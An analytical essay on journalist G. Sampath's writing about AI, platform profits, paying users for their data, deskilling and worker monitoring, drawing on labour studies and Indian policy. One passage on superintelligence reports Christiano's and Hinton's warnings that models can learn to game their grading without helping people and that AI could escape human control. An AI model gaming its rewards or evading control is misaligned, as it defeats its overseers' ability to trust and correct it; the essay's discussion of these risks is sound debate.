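# G. Sampath on generative AI, automation and the future of work

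## Sampath's writing on AI, and why he sets superintelligence aside

G. Sampath is an Indian journalist and the Social Affairs Editor of The Hindu, an English-language daily. He has written about artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of profit, ownership and labour, and thinks the more famous worry that machines might outthink and overpower humanity distracts from that discussion.

Sampath is a generalist. The Bangalore Literature Festival, in its note *G Sampath*, introduces him as a Delhi-based journalist and author who is The Hindu's Podcasts Editor, hosts its podcast In Focus and writes a satirical Sunday column, "Allegedly". According to Manthan's *G Sampath, Author & Journalist*, he also writes on labour rights, welfare and caste conflict, and was previously Books Editor at the newspaper Daily News and Analysis. He has a long-standing interest in labour and an occasional one in AI.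 In the spring of 2025, he hosted episodes for The Hindu on American tariffs, the caste census, police torture and the French Open.

### The record

Sampath made his signed argument about AI in a single column in The Hindu, "The politics of AI". It appeared in early 2018, probably in late February. The newspaper numbers its online articles in ascending order, and Sampath's number is slightly lower than that of Pranesh Prakash's *Is AI a danger to humanity?* (2018), which came out on 2 March. Sampath also cites advertising figures for 2017 and a forecast of AI spending for 2021, which fit that date.

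Seven years later, on 10 April 2025, he hosted *What does Generative AI mean for the working classes?*, a 52-minute podcast episode from The Hindu. His guest was Jason Resnikoff, a historian at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. A flood of ChatGPT pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli prompted the episode, which discussed what such software does to skilled and creative workers. The episode's description is unsigned and consists mostly of questions, so it is a poor guide to what Sampath believes.

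Two other episodes touch on the column's themes but are not about AI. On 31 March 2025 he interviewed the activist Usha Ramanathan for The Hindu about linking voter cards to Aadhaar, India's national identity database, which he had already criticised in the column. On 5 December 2025 The Hindu published his interview with Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation about a government order, soon withdrawn, to install a state app on every new phone. The argument he made under his own byline therefore predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and his work on generative AI consists of interviews.

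The column is useful in one respect, because Sampath made its forecasts before the technology took its present form and could not have fitted them to the outcome.

### Terms

Sampath wrote in 2018 about AI in general, and called "machine learning" the more precise name. Machine learning software works out its own rules from examples, whereas older software followed rules a programmer had written. Strictly, machine learning is one branch of AI, but it was the branch attracting all the commercial excitement. Most such systems at the time did a single job, such as recognising faces or reading scans.

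Generative AI is software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code after training on large amounts of human work. Automation, which is much older and broader, means having machines do tasks that people were paid to do. Only some uses of generative AI are automation. A publisher who uses it to turn a photograph into a Ghibli-style book cover has probably automated an illustrator's work, but someone who does the same with a holiday photograph for fun has not, if they would never have paid an illustrator to draw it.

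A platform is a business, such as Google, Facebook or Uber, that connects groups of users and records what they do. Platforms matter in the column because these records train the algorithms that Sampath thinks will generate the next round of profits.

Sampath describes AI as substituting dead labour for living labour, terms he takes from Karl Marx. Living labour is work that someone is doing now, and dead labour is past work stored in machines and other capital. A weaver at a loom is living labour, and the loom holds the dead labour of the people who built it. The terms suit generative AI even better than the software Sampath was writing about. A translation program has learned from millions of sentences written by human translators, so their past work competes, in a fairly literal sense, with translators working today.

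### The argument from the body

Sampath opens the column with HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Agent Smith, the software policeman of *The Matrix*. He complains that such characters have hijacked public discussion and encouraged an obsession with superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any human that will turn out either good or evil and make people either immortals or slaves. He also calls this idea "the Singularity", a term other writers usually reserve for the moment when machines start to improve themselves faster than people can follow.

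Sampath grants that machine learning will continue to surpass people in specific domains, such as medical diagnosis and facial recognition, but he thinks an AI that matches human intelligence in all respects is unlikely. He argues that human intelligence owes its nature to the biological body it sits in, which millions of years of evolution have refined through feedback, and that AI technology cannot replicate this.

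Sampath's argument is missing a step. Even if he is right that no machine can replicate an evolved body, it follows only that no machine can become intelligent in the way that people did. Machines might still be able to do what intelligent people do, unless the human way is the only way, and he gives no reason to think it is. A pocket calculator adds better than a clerk, with nothing resembling a clerk's nervous system. Addition is admittedly an easy example, and perhaps judgement or common sense does depend on having a body. But that claim needs an argument, which Sampath does not attempt in his short newspaper column.

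His own account of data also provides grounds for a reply. Later in the column he insists that AI depends on the record of what people write, search for and do, which only humans can produce. If so, AI learns second-hand much of what people have learned from their bodies and from evolution. For example, a model can learn about burns from the many descriptions people have written. Whether second-hand experience is enough is an empirical question, and AI companies have been testing it on an enormous scale since 2018.

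Sampath might mean either of two things. On a strict reading, human intelligence is the intelligence of an evolved biological creature, and nothing else could count as matching it. No test score could refute that, and even a robot with excellent hands would not qualify. The strict reading may well be true, but it is of little use to a worker or a government because it implies nothing about what machines will be able to do. On a practical reading, Sampath is predicting that some human abilities will stay out of reach of machines that lack such a body.

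Paid work is one place to check those predictions. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested AI agents (systems that carry out a job over many steps on their own) on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. Evaluators judged the best agent's work to be at least as good as the human professional's on 2.5% of the projects.

The low score lends Sampath little support. It measures what agents could do in October 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since. Remote freelance work also requires little use of a body, because the worker delivers everything through a computer, so the agents' failures may have nothing to do with lacking one. The index doesn't cover nursing or plumbing. The agents also fit poorly with the picture of AI as a collection of specialists, each better than people in its own domain. They are general-purpose models that take on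 whole jobs, though in that first test they nearly always fell short of the professional.

A fairer test of the practical reading would look at the abilities that evolution has had longest to refine. People see without effort, an ability that is very old in evolutionary terms, but they find more recent skills such as writing and algebra hard. If Sampath is right, we would expect machines to stall for years at the older kind of task while they kept improving at the newer kind. Weak results at one point in time would not be enough, because trouble reading images, for example, could just as well come from how engineers currently feed images to the models.

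So the argument from the body remains unproven as a forecast, but Sampath's case about labour does not rely on it. In the same column he predicts that AI will eliminate skilled service jobs, and he does not think this requires a machine that matches human intelligence in all respects. Employers pay for output, which a machine can produce without being anything like the person it replaces.

### Is superintelligence a distraction?

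Sampath's other opening claim is that the Singularity "is not what humanity needs to worry about right now". This claim about priorities doesn't depend on his claim about bodies, though he presents the two together. Someone could think superintelligence is possible and still put wages and ownership first, because those harms are already here. Sampath's ending suggests that he sees the priorities this way, since he warns that without political control over data, most people risk becoming well-fed sheep on a digital farm, "even without the rise of a 'superintelligence'".

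Other writers also thought present-day AI deserved more attention than superintelligence, but their arguments did not depend on evolved bodies. In a comment piece in The Guardian (2018), published on 25 February, within days of Sampath's column, the author wondered whether the obsession with a speculative future might serve to divert attention from the AI that "a handful of powerful corporations" already controlled. The author framed this as something a conspiracy theorist might ask, and it is more a suspicion than a finding. Prakash made the simpler point that thinking machines were far off while "weak AI", the kind that translates text or recognises faces, was everywhere. In the Carnegie India podcast episode *Beyond Superintelligence* (Singh and Kapoor, 2025), the guest, Sayash Kapoor, described AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, whose effects will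 unfold over decades.

The claim about bodies would also not have been enough by itself to justify setting superintelligence aside. Even an unlikely danger can merit precautions, which is why people insure their houses against fire. And a machine could be dangerous if it were good enough at the things that bring power, such as planning, persuasion or writing software, even if it were very bad at judging whether a mango is ripe.

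Some eminent researchers hold the opposing view. Paul Christiano has long warned that AI systems could take control away from people. He helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, in which a model learns how to behave from people's ratings. He worries that because developers reward models for high scores, a model can learn to game the grading without actually helping people. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the neural-network research behind today's AI, has warned that machines may come to outthink people and that nobody yet knows how to keep such machines under control.

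Neither warning resembles the films that Sampath makes fun of. In Christiano's warning, the trouble comes from a machine pursuing what its training rewarded when that differs from what its makers wanted. The machine doesn't have to be good or evil, and pointing out that it has no evolved body doesn't address the problem.

The warnings do cast doubt on the phrase "right now". That judgement was defensible in early 2018, when no general-purpose system was in sight, although even then one could object that a method of control might take many years to invent, so people should start worrying early. Hinton's remark that the method is still missing gives that objection some force. In 2026 the judgement needs a new defence. Kapoor's is the best available, because it concerns how quickly societies put a technology to use, and firms may take years to adopt what an agent can already do. It would not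 reassure Christiano, though, because his worry starts with how developers train the models, which slow adoption by ordinary firms does not change.

The two worries also compete less clearly than they did in 2018. Back then, one could attribute job losses to narrow tools and a takeover to an imaginary machine. Now both worries are about the same models, and to address either one, a government would need to know what the models can do, who runs them and who can switch them off. Neither the Guardian's author nor Sampath gave evidence that concern about one crowds out concern about the other, though time and political attention are limited, and a minister preparing for a takeover may have less of both for severance pay.

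Sampath and Christiano disagree mainly over who ends up in control. In Sampath's picture of the farm, AI supervises the flock, and a farmer owns the AI and sells the wool. Christiano fears that the owners will lose control too. If the companies can keep their systems obedient, the main question is, as Sampath says, how power and income are distributed among people, and it becomes more pressing as the systems become more capable. If they cannot, dividing the profits more fairly will not help much.

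## Who profits from AI, and whether users should be paid for their data

In his column in The Hindu, Sampath starts his account of who gains from AI in the 1970s. He treats AI as the latest of several ways companies have kept up their profits, and he bases his demand that they pay for data on that history.

### From falling profits to platforms

Sampath writes that capitalism faced a crisis of profitability in the 1970s. He notes that people disagree about the causes, without taking a side. He is more interested in the response, which was globalisation and financialisation, meaning a growing role for finance in the economy. Investors could now send money across borders to wherever it earned most, and buy state-owned companies cheaply. Companies could practise "labour arbitrage", moving work to places where people would do it for less.

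In his account this helped profits, but wages took a smaller share, and because workers are also customers, households borrowed to keep spending. Lending to them made finance bigger still. Digitalisation followed in the 1990s and gave companies the means to reach the markets that globalisation had opened. Platforms came next, and their owners use the data they collect to build AI services that they can eventually sell. Sampath thinks future profits depend on AI, judging by who was paying for it. He cites a forecast by the research firm International Data Corporation that worldwide spending on AI would reach $57.6 billion by 2021, with Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft making most of the investment.

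Some of these links are weaker than others. Digitalisation may well have rescued profits without having happened for that reason. Computer chips were getting cheaper anyway, and a company with healthy profits would have wanted them too. The heavy investment in AI shows only that five companies expected it to be profitable, and they could be wrong. But little of Sampath's later argument depends on his account of the 1970s. A reader who doubts that there was ever a crisis of profitability could still accept everything he says about platforms.

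Sampath describes the result of globalisation as "a diminishing share of wages in profits", an odd phrase, since wages are not part of profits. The usual measure is the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. The International Labour Organization's *India Wage Report* (2018) put India's labour share at 35.4% in 2013, down from 38.5% in 1981.

The Indian figure is old, and it is hard to estimate because more than half of India's workers are self-employed. A shopkeeper's income is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her shop, and statisticians have to decide how to split it. So the exact level is uncertain, but the change is in the direction Sampath describes. Most of the fall he had in mind came before companies used much AI, so we can't use it to judge how AI affects wages.

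Sampath uses Uber as his model of the whole process. Investors covered years of losses while the company spread across the world with fares that local taxis could not match. It owned no cars and, as Sampath puts it, employed no drivers, but it had data about customers and their journeys, and an algorithm that used them. Vipra (2024) describes platforms following the same strategy, using venture capital to sell below cost until their competitors have gone, and adds that they then put prices back up.

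That extra step offers another explanation of the profit. Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023, from its cut of fares and deliveries rather than from selling AI. Its data surely helped, but a company with patient investors and few surviving rivals can raise prices without much data on its riders, so Uber seems a better example of what cheap capital can do than of what data can do. The claim that it employed no drivers is also out of date. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's British drivers were workers, entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday.

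Sampath takes the general theory from Nick Srnicek's book *Platform Capitalism*. Srnicek compares platforms to oil rigs, well placed to extract data because every interaction between users passes through them. *The challenges of platform capitalism*, an article from the British think tank IPPR, also describes data as these firms' basic resource and the source of their advantage over competitors. This advantage grows with size, because a bigger platform collects more data. Sampath's evidence is that Facebook and Google, which produce no content, took 25% of the world's advertising revenue in 2017 and 60% of online advertising.

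He adds his own prediction that the point of collecting all this data is to train algorithms, rather than to sell the data or target advertisements better. Eight years later, this is half right. Companies do sell AI, and ChatGPT has paying subscribers. But OpenAI had no social network or search engine when it built ChatGPT, and trained it largely on text that other people had published. Facebook's owner, Meta (2026), reported that advertising brought in $196 billion of its $201 billion revenue in 2025. Meta uses AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see, so some of that revenue comes from AI, though users don't pay for the AI themselves.

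### Does typing a search query count as work?

Sampath's most ambitious claim is that AI cannot break the link between labour and economic value. He argues that a woman who writes a Facebook post or types into Google is producing data. Eating, sleeping and living her life keep her able to produce more, much as a factory worker has to recover overnight to work the next day. Without people like her, the databases would run out of new data, even though AI may replace living labour with dead labour. He concludes that the "original owner-producers" of data should get their share of the profits.

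Srnicek's *Platform Capitalism*, which Sampath relies on, does not support him here. Srnicek argues that most of what users do online is not labour in Marx's sense, and treats their data as a raw material that platforms appropriate. If users are workers, they can ask for wages and perhaps form a union, but if their data is more like oil under common land, the obvious demands are a tax or public ownership. Within a few paragraphs, Sampath calls data oil when he explains the companies' profits and the product of labour when he explains what they owe.

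The ordinary use of the word "work" supports Srnicek. Someone who searches for a bus timetable wants to catch a bus, and the record of the search is a by-product. But ordinary usage doesn't settle the question, because people often do valuable unpaid work without thinking of it as work. Someone who writes a careful restaurant review, or answers strangers' programming questions every evening, is a much better example for Sampath than someone looking up a timetable.

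Even if all of it is labour, his inference has a gap, because AI's need for human data does not settle how much any one person's data is worth. Meta would have no business if all its users deleted their accounts, but its algorithms would work just as well if only one did. A company that bargains with users one at a time therefore has no reason to offer them much.

The link between labour and value doesn't protect anybody's income either. By Sampath's reasoning, a radiologist who loses her job to software still produces value when she uses Google, but she doesn't get a salary for it.

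Sampath's claim that AI can't survive without human sources is less secure than it was in 2018. Developers now train models partly on text that other models have written, and on problems where a computer can check the answer, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid. But those models first learned from human writing, and companies still want fresh data about what people buy and say. The claim probably holds for now, though companies may need less from each person than he expected.

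### What the payment would come to

Suppose a government acted on Sampath's argument by making Meta give its entire profit to its users. Meta's net income for 2025 was $60.46 billion, and an average of 3.58 billion people used at least one of its apps each day in December. Divided equally among them, the profit would come to $16.89 each for the year, or about $1.40 a month.

Without a one-off tax charge that cut Meta's profit that year, the payment would have been roughly $21 instead of $17. Counting people who use the apps less than daily would lower it. Sharing out all of the revenue would give $56 but leave nothing to pay for engineers, electricity or computers. Even $17 overstates what the data earned, because it attributes none of the profit to the staff's skill, the software or the $72 billion that Meta spent on buildings and equipment in 2025.

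An equal split also hides large differences between countries. According to exchange4media's *The Third Force*, Meta's gross advertising revenue in India was 22,730 crore rupees in the year to March 2024 (a crore is ten million). If Meta had 500 million Indian users, a round guess, that comes to about 455 rupees ($5.50) each for the year. In the last quarter of 2023, the most recent period for which Meta published regional figures, it reported revenue of $68.44 per Facebook user in the US and Canada. That is around ten times as much in three months as an Indian user brought in over a year. The two calculations count users differently, and the quarter included Christmas, but the gap is far too large to be explained by those differences.

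Advertisers pay more to reach people with more money to spend, so a scheme that paid users according to what their data earned would pay Americans much more than Indians for the same activity, even though Indian users may well spend longer on the apps. Sampath wants a more equitable distribution, but paying people the market value of their data would not produce one between countries. He does not say whether he wants individual payments at market value, an equal dividend or something else.

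### Bargaining, taxes and licences

One reply is that users should bargain together, since their strength lies in numbers. In 2018, the year of Sampath's column, Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl proposed organisations that would negotiate over data on behalf of their members, much as a union does over pay. This is the natural remedy if users are workers, but a strike would be difficult. A union of Indian Facebook users would need millions of people to stay away from their friends and family groups for a share of $5.50 a year. Ownership of the data is also hard to assign, since a conversation belongs to at least two people and a wedding photograph may show two hundred.

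Srnicek suggests a different approach in the interview *Post-Work*. The public would own the data collectively and hire a company such as Google to train algorithms on it, as one might hire a factory to process a raw material. The company would get a fee, and the public would own the product. This avoids having to put a price on anybody's search history, but it requires a public body that people trust with the data and that knows how to negotiate with Google.

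Taxation is simpler, because the state already has a way of collecting it. Outlook Business' *Meta Says It Paid Nearly ₹6,000 Cr Tax To Indian Government* reported that Meta paid $652 million in income tax in India in 2025. That is about $1.30 for each of the 500 million users guessed at above. A government can spend tax revenue on people who have never been online. The profit can be hard to find, though. Storyboard18 reported that Google's Indian company took in 34,742 crore rupees of gross advertising revenue in the year to March 2025 and paid 32,047.6 crore of it, or 92%, to Google Asia Pacific for the advertising space.

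India used to get around this with an equalisation levy, a tax on what foreign companies earned from online advertising, whether or not they booked a profit in India. Facebook's Indian company paid 907 crore rupees under the levy in the year to March 2022, according to exchange4media's *Meta ad revenue jumps 74% in 2022*. The government abolished the levy on advertising in April 2025, so on this point India has moved away from what Sampath wanted.

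Indian officials have gone furthest with licences for training data. On 8 December 2025 the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade released a working paper by an eight-member committee. The committee proposed a blanket licence under which developers could train on copyrighted works but would have to pay the owners royalties set under the law, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. Developers would need lawful access to a work, for example by buying the book, and owners could not opt out, according to Mondaq. Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025) reports that developers would owe royalties only once they launched their product commercially.

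The scheme solves the bargaining problem because nobody has to negotiate with millions of authors and no author can hold out for more. Scaria (2026) asks in *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* whether such a payment is really a tax, and it looks like one when the payer can't avoid it and the recipient can't refuse it. That is not necessarily a fault, but it means that authors would depend on officials to set a decent rate.

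It is also not yet law. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026, but Hindustan Times reported in October, in *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026), that the committee had still not prepared one. Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court has leaned towards allowing AI companies to train models without a licence. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in 2024 for training ChatGPT on its articles without permission, and asked the court to stop OpenAI using them during the case. Justice Amit Bansal refused on 24 July 2026. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports the judge's provisional view that the training falls under an existing exception to copyright, and his worry that developing a model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from many sources.

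The blanket licence would address that worry because a developer would need only one. The judge's economic argument therefore counts much less against the committee's proposal than against separate deals with thousands of publishers. Both sides have since challenged the ruling. ANI argues that the exception for private or personal use, including research, does not cover commercial use on this scale, and the appeal judges listed its case for 5 December, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). OpenAI filed its own challenge on 21 November. It wants the court to rule that Indian copyright law cannot cover training done abroad, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026). If OpenAI wins, a royalty for Indian authors would probably have to depend on AI being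 sold in India, wherever it was trained.

Even if the committee's proposal is adopted, most of the people Sampath was writing about would receive nothing, because royalties go to copyright owners. A search query or a record of someone's taxi rides is unlikely to count as a literary work, and a royalty paid to a news agency may not reach its reporters.

### Aadhaar and the law on personal data

Sampath thinks the Indian state, like private companies, is mining personal data. Aadhaar, the national identity system, links a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. He calls it "India's own data-mining initiative". Comparing data to oil, he describes Aadhaar as an attempt to run a single pipeline through many oil rigs, which would give whoever controlled it a free and endless stream of personal data to monetise.

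Sampath is right that a common number makes it much easier to combine a bank's records on a customer with a phone company's. But he gives no evidence for his claim that free access to the data was the project's aim. The government says Aadhaar exists to get welfare payments to the right people and to weed out duplicate and fake claimants. It also says the system collects little information about anyone and does not record why a person is proving her identity.

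In September 2018, some months after the column, the Supreme Court largely accepted the government's case. By four votes to one, it upheld Aadhaar for welfare benefits and income tax. It also struck down the part of the law that had let private companies demand Aadhaar under a contract, and ended the compulsory linking of the number to bank accounts and mobile phones. The majority took the danger of commercial use seriously but did not find that the project was designed for it. Parliament partly restored private use in 2019 by letting banks and phone companies use Aadhaar if the customer agreed, and in 2025 the government extended voluntary use to other private firms whose services it considers to be in the public interest. Confirming a customer's identity falls well short of the unlimited stream that Sampath described, though a customer who needs a phone may not feel entirely free to refuse.

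Most of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, the wider law on personal data, is not yet in force. Individuals' rights, companies' duties and the penalties for breaches start on 13 May 2027, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026). The law firm Maheshwari & Co. lists the rights as access, correction, erasure and the withdrawal of consent. People will be able to tell a company to stop using their data, but they will have no right to be paid for it, and any penalties will go to the government. The Act also excludes personal data that people have made public themselves, so it gives them no control over the open posts and blogs that are so useful for training AI.

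One part of the Act could, with some changes, serve Sampath's purpose. Since November 2026, companies with a net worth of at least two crore rupees have been able to apply to become "consent managers", through which people can give, review and withdraw consent in one place. A consent manager with fifty million customers would have the strength of numbers that a single user lacks, although its role under the Act is to handle permissions, not to negotiate a price. Applications go to the Data Protection Board, which for now has nobody to approve them. Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) reported that the board's posts were all still vacant on 14 November, the day the government announced that applications were open.

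## Deskilling, monitoring and the bargaining power of creative and office workers

The Hindu introduced Sampath's podcast episode by contrasting Studio Ghibli's hand-drawn films with ChatGPT's quick imitations. The newspaper asked whether generative AI continues the history of automation and deskilling, whether it is a way to watch workers more closely, and what it means for the "creator economy", the people who earn a living making things for an online audience.

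In his 2018 column, Sampath predicted that AI would eliminate skilled service jobs. His guest, Jason Resnikoff, has instead argued in his own publications that employers mostly keep the jobs and make them worse.

### How a skilled job becomes a cheap one

Deskilling means redesigning a job so that it needs less skill, which makes the worker cheaper and easier to replace. The Marxist writer Harry Braverman held that industrial capitalism tends to break craft work into small pieces. In *Contesting the Idea of Progress*, Resnikoff applies Braverman's idea of deskilling to screenwriters.

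A screenwriter thinks up a story, drafts it and revises it. A studio that wants to pay less can split these into separate tasks and use software for the drafting. It then needs someone to feed scenarios into the software and a "finisher" to polish the resulting script. Neither needs to be able to write a film from scratch, so more people can do the work, and a studio that dislikes one finisher's terms can hire another. The writer therefore loses bargaining power even if the studio hires her as the finisher.

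Resnikoff takes his historical example from the office, where employers bought computers in the decades after the Second World War to cut their clerical payroll. They replaced skilled secretaries and clerks with large numbers of badly paid women who punched data into cards, and ended up with more clerical workers than before, in duller and faster jobs. Later they gave middle managers desktop computers and had them do their own typing and filing. In *Labor's End* (2022), he treats "automation" as an ideology more than a technology, and he thinks employers now use the word "AI" in the same way, to make their own decisions look like inevitable progress.

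His view of the technology is less convincing. In November 2025 he told Checa, in *Workers must challenge the narrative of tech progress*, that language models are narrow tools, useful but not revolutionary. That was already doubtful, because general-purpose agents were on sale by then. This matters for his thesis because a studio needs a writer to finish a machine's script only if the machine can't do so itself. If an agent can draft, revise and check a script well enough, the writer still loses her bargaining power in the way Sampath predicted.

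A worker can also lose skill without anyone redesigning her job. Arvind Karunakaran, who studies work and organisations, says in a Stanford Engineering podcast that AI can make people faster in the short run but degrade their skills over time. A translator who spends five years only correcting machine drafts may find it harder to go back to translating from a blank page, which would also make it harder to refuse more correction work.

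### It depends which tasks the machine takes

Automation can remove either the simple or the skilled part of a job. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare two groups of American office workers whose routine tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and kept the difficult reconciliations. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing calculations that had once needed training, and kept the counting and stocking.

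Between 1980 and 2018, inventory clerks' average pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour after inflation, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million. This fits the pattern Resnikoff describes, with more people in worse jobs. Accounting clerks saw nearly the reverse, as their pay rose from about $13 to $18 an hour and their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million.

To check whether these two examples were typical, the economists studied 303 occupations in their paper *Expertise*. They compared official descriptions of each occupation's tasks in 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had gone and which were new, and judged how expert a task was by how specialised the words describing it were. This simple measure predicts pay even among occupations that require similar education. Pay rose and employment fell where automation removed inexpert tasks, and the reverse happened where it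 removed expert ones.

This is a pattern across occupations, so it can't prove what caused the change in any one of them. Autor and Thompson admit that the number of accounting clerks might have fallen because software let each clerk do more and employers needed only so much accounting. The data also stop in 2018. Still, the study suggests it is more useful to ask which tasks remain in a job after automation, and how many people can do them, than to ask whether AI deskills work in general.

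For an illustrator, the outcome depends largely on how fussy the customer is and how many mistakes the software still makes. If a publisher needs someone who can spot bad anatomy, keep a character consistent over forty pages and redraw what the software got wrong, the trained illustrator is in a similar position to an accounting clerk. If the publisher is happy with the first picture that looks nice, anyone in the office can make the cover.

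Deskilling, despite its name, also benefits some workers. Someone who could never have qualified as an inventory clerk in 1980 might have been glad of the job in 2018, even at the lower wage. Resnikoff looks at the change from the position of the skilled worker who already has the job, which is reasonable for a former union organiser but leaves out the workers who can now get it.

### What happened to freelancers and employees

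The effects of generative AI are likely to appear early among freelancers, because a client can stop hiring them without dismissing anybody. The economists Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied more than a million job posts on a large freelancing platform between July 2021 and July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21% relative to posts for more manual work. Image generators cut posts for image creation by 17%.

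The remaining writing and coding posts were more complex and offered higher pay, as expected if the software had taken the easy jobs. This matches the pattern for accounting clerks and is evidence against a simple story of deskilling. But freelancers can still earn less overall when there are fewer jobs to share, even if each job pays more. In another study of an online platform, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou followed individual freelancers in the most affected occupations and found that they got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. A strong record did not protect them, and the best freelancers may even have lost more.

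Employees fared differently. In 2023 and 2024, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers, including journalists, programmers and office clerks, in eleven occupations exposed to AI, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had made no measurable difference to either, and the results ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two. The workers reported saving about 3% of their time. Danish employees have contracts, and many have unions, so an employer who needs less writing has reason to cut its freelance budget before anybody's salary.

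All three studies measured the effects of chatbots and image generators much weaker than the agents of 2026. They are decent evidence that the effects reach freelancers first and that pay per job and pay per person can move in opposite directions, but their estimates of the size of the effects are out of date.

None of this applies very directly to Studio Ghibli, since people watch its films partly because Ghibli made them. A creator whose audience follows her personally has some of the same protection, but an illustrator who draws anonymous book covers does not. Even a creator with loyal followers faces more competition for new ones, because people who could never draw can now post pictures too.

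### When the novice catches up with the expert

In several early experiments, AI helped less skilled workers most. The best known is by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company as it gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and the least skilled improved by about a third, and the most skilled hardly at all. The assistant was trained on past conversations to suggest replies that had worked, so its suggestions partly gave beginners the best agents' methods.

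Suppose a novice resolves three problems an hour and an experienced colleague resolves five. With the AI assistant, the novice resolves four and the colleague still resolves five. A company that pays for results would raise the novice's pay by a third. But the colleague's lead has shrunk from two problems an hour to one, so her case for a higher salary is half as strong. If she asks for a raise, the company can more easily imagine managing without her.

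Whether the novice gets the raise depends on how many other novices are available. If anyone can reach four problems an hour after a week with the software, the company has little reason to pay more than it takes to fill the job. The novice's gain is safest when demand for the service grows along with her output, because the company then wants more people and has to compete for them.

Employers may not even have to use AI to benefit from it. Subhamoy Maitra, a computer scientist at the Indian Statistical Institute in Kolkata, argues in The Wire that talk of AI replacing programmers pushes wages down by creating uncertainty. He compares programmers to India's data entry operators, whose wages collapsed two decades ago when they became easy to replace. He also says that AI can write basic code but struggles with the changing demands of real software, which understates what current coding agents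 can do. But better agents strengthen his point about wages, because programmers are more likely to accept a poor offer if they believe AI could replace them. He offers no pay data, so his argument remains a plausible account of how Indian software firms might bargain.

### Watching the work

Resnikoff thinks the technology has changed most in monitoring. He writes that digital platforms are "not particularly good workers" but "very effective bosses". His examples are the algorithms that push Amazon's warehouse staff to work faster and the apps that speed up ride-hailing drivers.

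Software of this kind is common in ordinary firms as well. For a study published in 2025, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asked more than 6,000 managers in six member countries whether their firms used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States 90% of firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. But the category is broad enough to include programs that only draw up shift rotas, so these figures do not measure how many people work under close surveillance.

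Most of this monitoring doesn't need generative AI. A warehouse scanner can time a worker with very simple software. Generative AI makes the biggest difference in offices, where the work consists of emails, calls and documents. A call-centre supervisor could once listen to a few calls a week, whereas a language model can read and grade a transcript of every call. Deskilling makes monitoring easier, because counting the machine drafts a translator has corrected by lunchtime is simpler than judging how well she is translating a novel. The records can then train the next version of the software, which brings back the question of who should be paid for data.

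Resnikoff also warns that companies use the word "AI" to hide workers. French supermarkets boasted of AI that spotted shoplifters, when people in Madagascar were watching the cameras for €90 to €100 a month. Workers in the Philippines handled more than 70% of the orders at American drive-through restaurants that a supplier had described as AI-driven. He adds that Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, where customers leave without queuing to pay, relied on workers in India who watched footage and wrote the bills. Amazon disputes that description, but says its staff did check a minority of purchases, as well as labelling data to improve the system.

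### Fifty workers instead of a hundred

The Indian economist Prabhat Patnaik (2024) uses an example in MacroScan's *AI and Employment* to show that the technology does not determine who gains from it. A hundred workers produce 100 units. With AI, fifty workers can produce the same amount. The employer can dismiss the other fifty, or all hundred can work half the hours for the same pay.

To illustrate the difference, suppose each unit sells for ₹1,000, each worker earns ₹600 a day, and the software is free.

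| | Workers | Hours each | Total wages | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | Full | ₹60,000 | ₹40,000 |
| Layoffs | 50 | Full | ₹30,000 | ₹70,000 |
| Layoffs, then pay falls to ₹500 | 50 | Full | ₹25,000 | ₹75,000 |
| Shorter hours, same daily pay | 100 | Half | ₹60,000 | ₹40,000 |

The third row results from what Marx called the reserve army of labour, the unemployed and underemployed people whose availability holds wages down. The fifty workers who kept their jobs are in no position to ask for more pay, because their fifty former colleagues would gladly take those jobs.

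In the last row the workers take the entire gain, as free time. The owner has no reason to buy the software, and would be worse off if he had to pay for it. If a rival chooses layoffs and cuts its prices, he may go out of business. Patnaik concludes that capitalism leads to layoffs and that sharing the work belongs to socialism. That is too simple, because unions and governments in capitalist countries won the eight-hour day and the weekend. One compromise would be to employ 75 workers for two-thirds of their old hours at full daily pay, which would cost ₹45,000 and leave the owner ₹55,000. But a deal like that usually has to cover a whole industry, so that no firm can undercut it.

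Bivens and Zipperer (2024) take a similar position in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*. They blame weak wage growth on employers' excess power and say that blaming technology distracts from that power.

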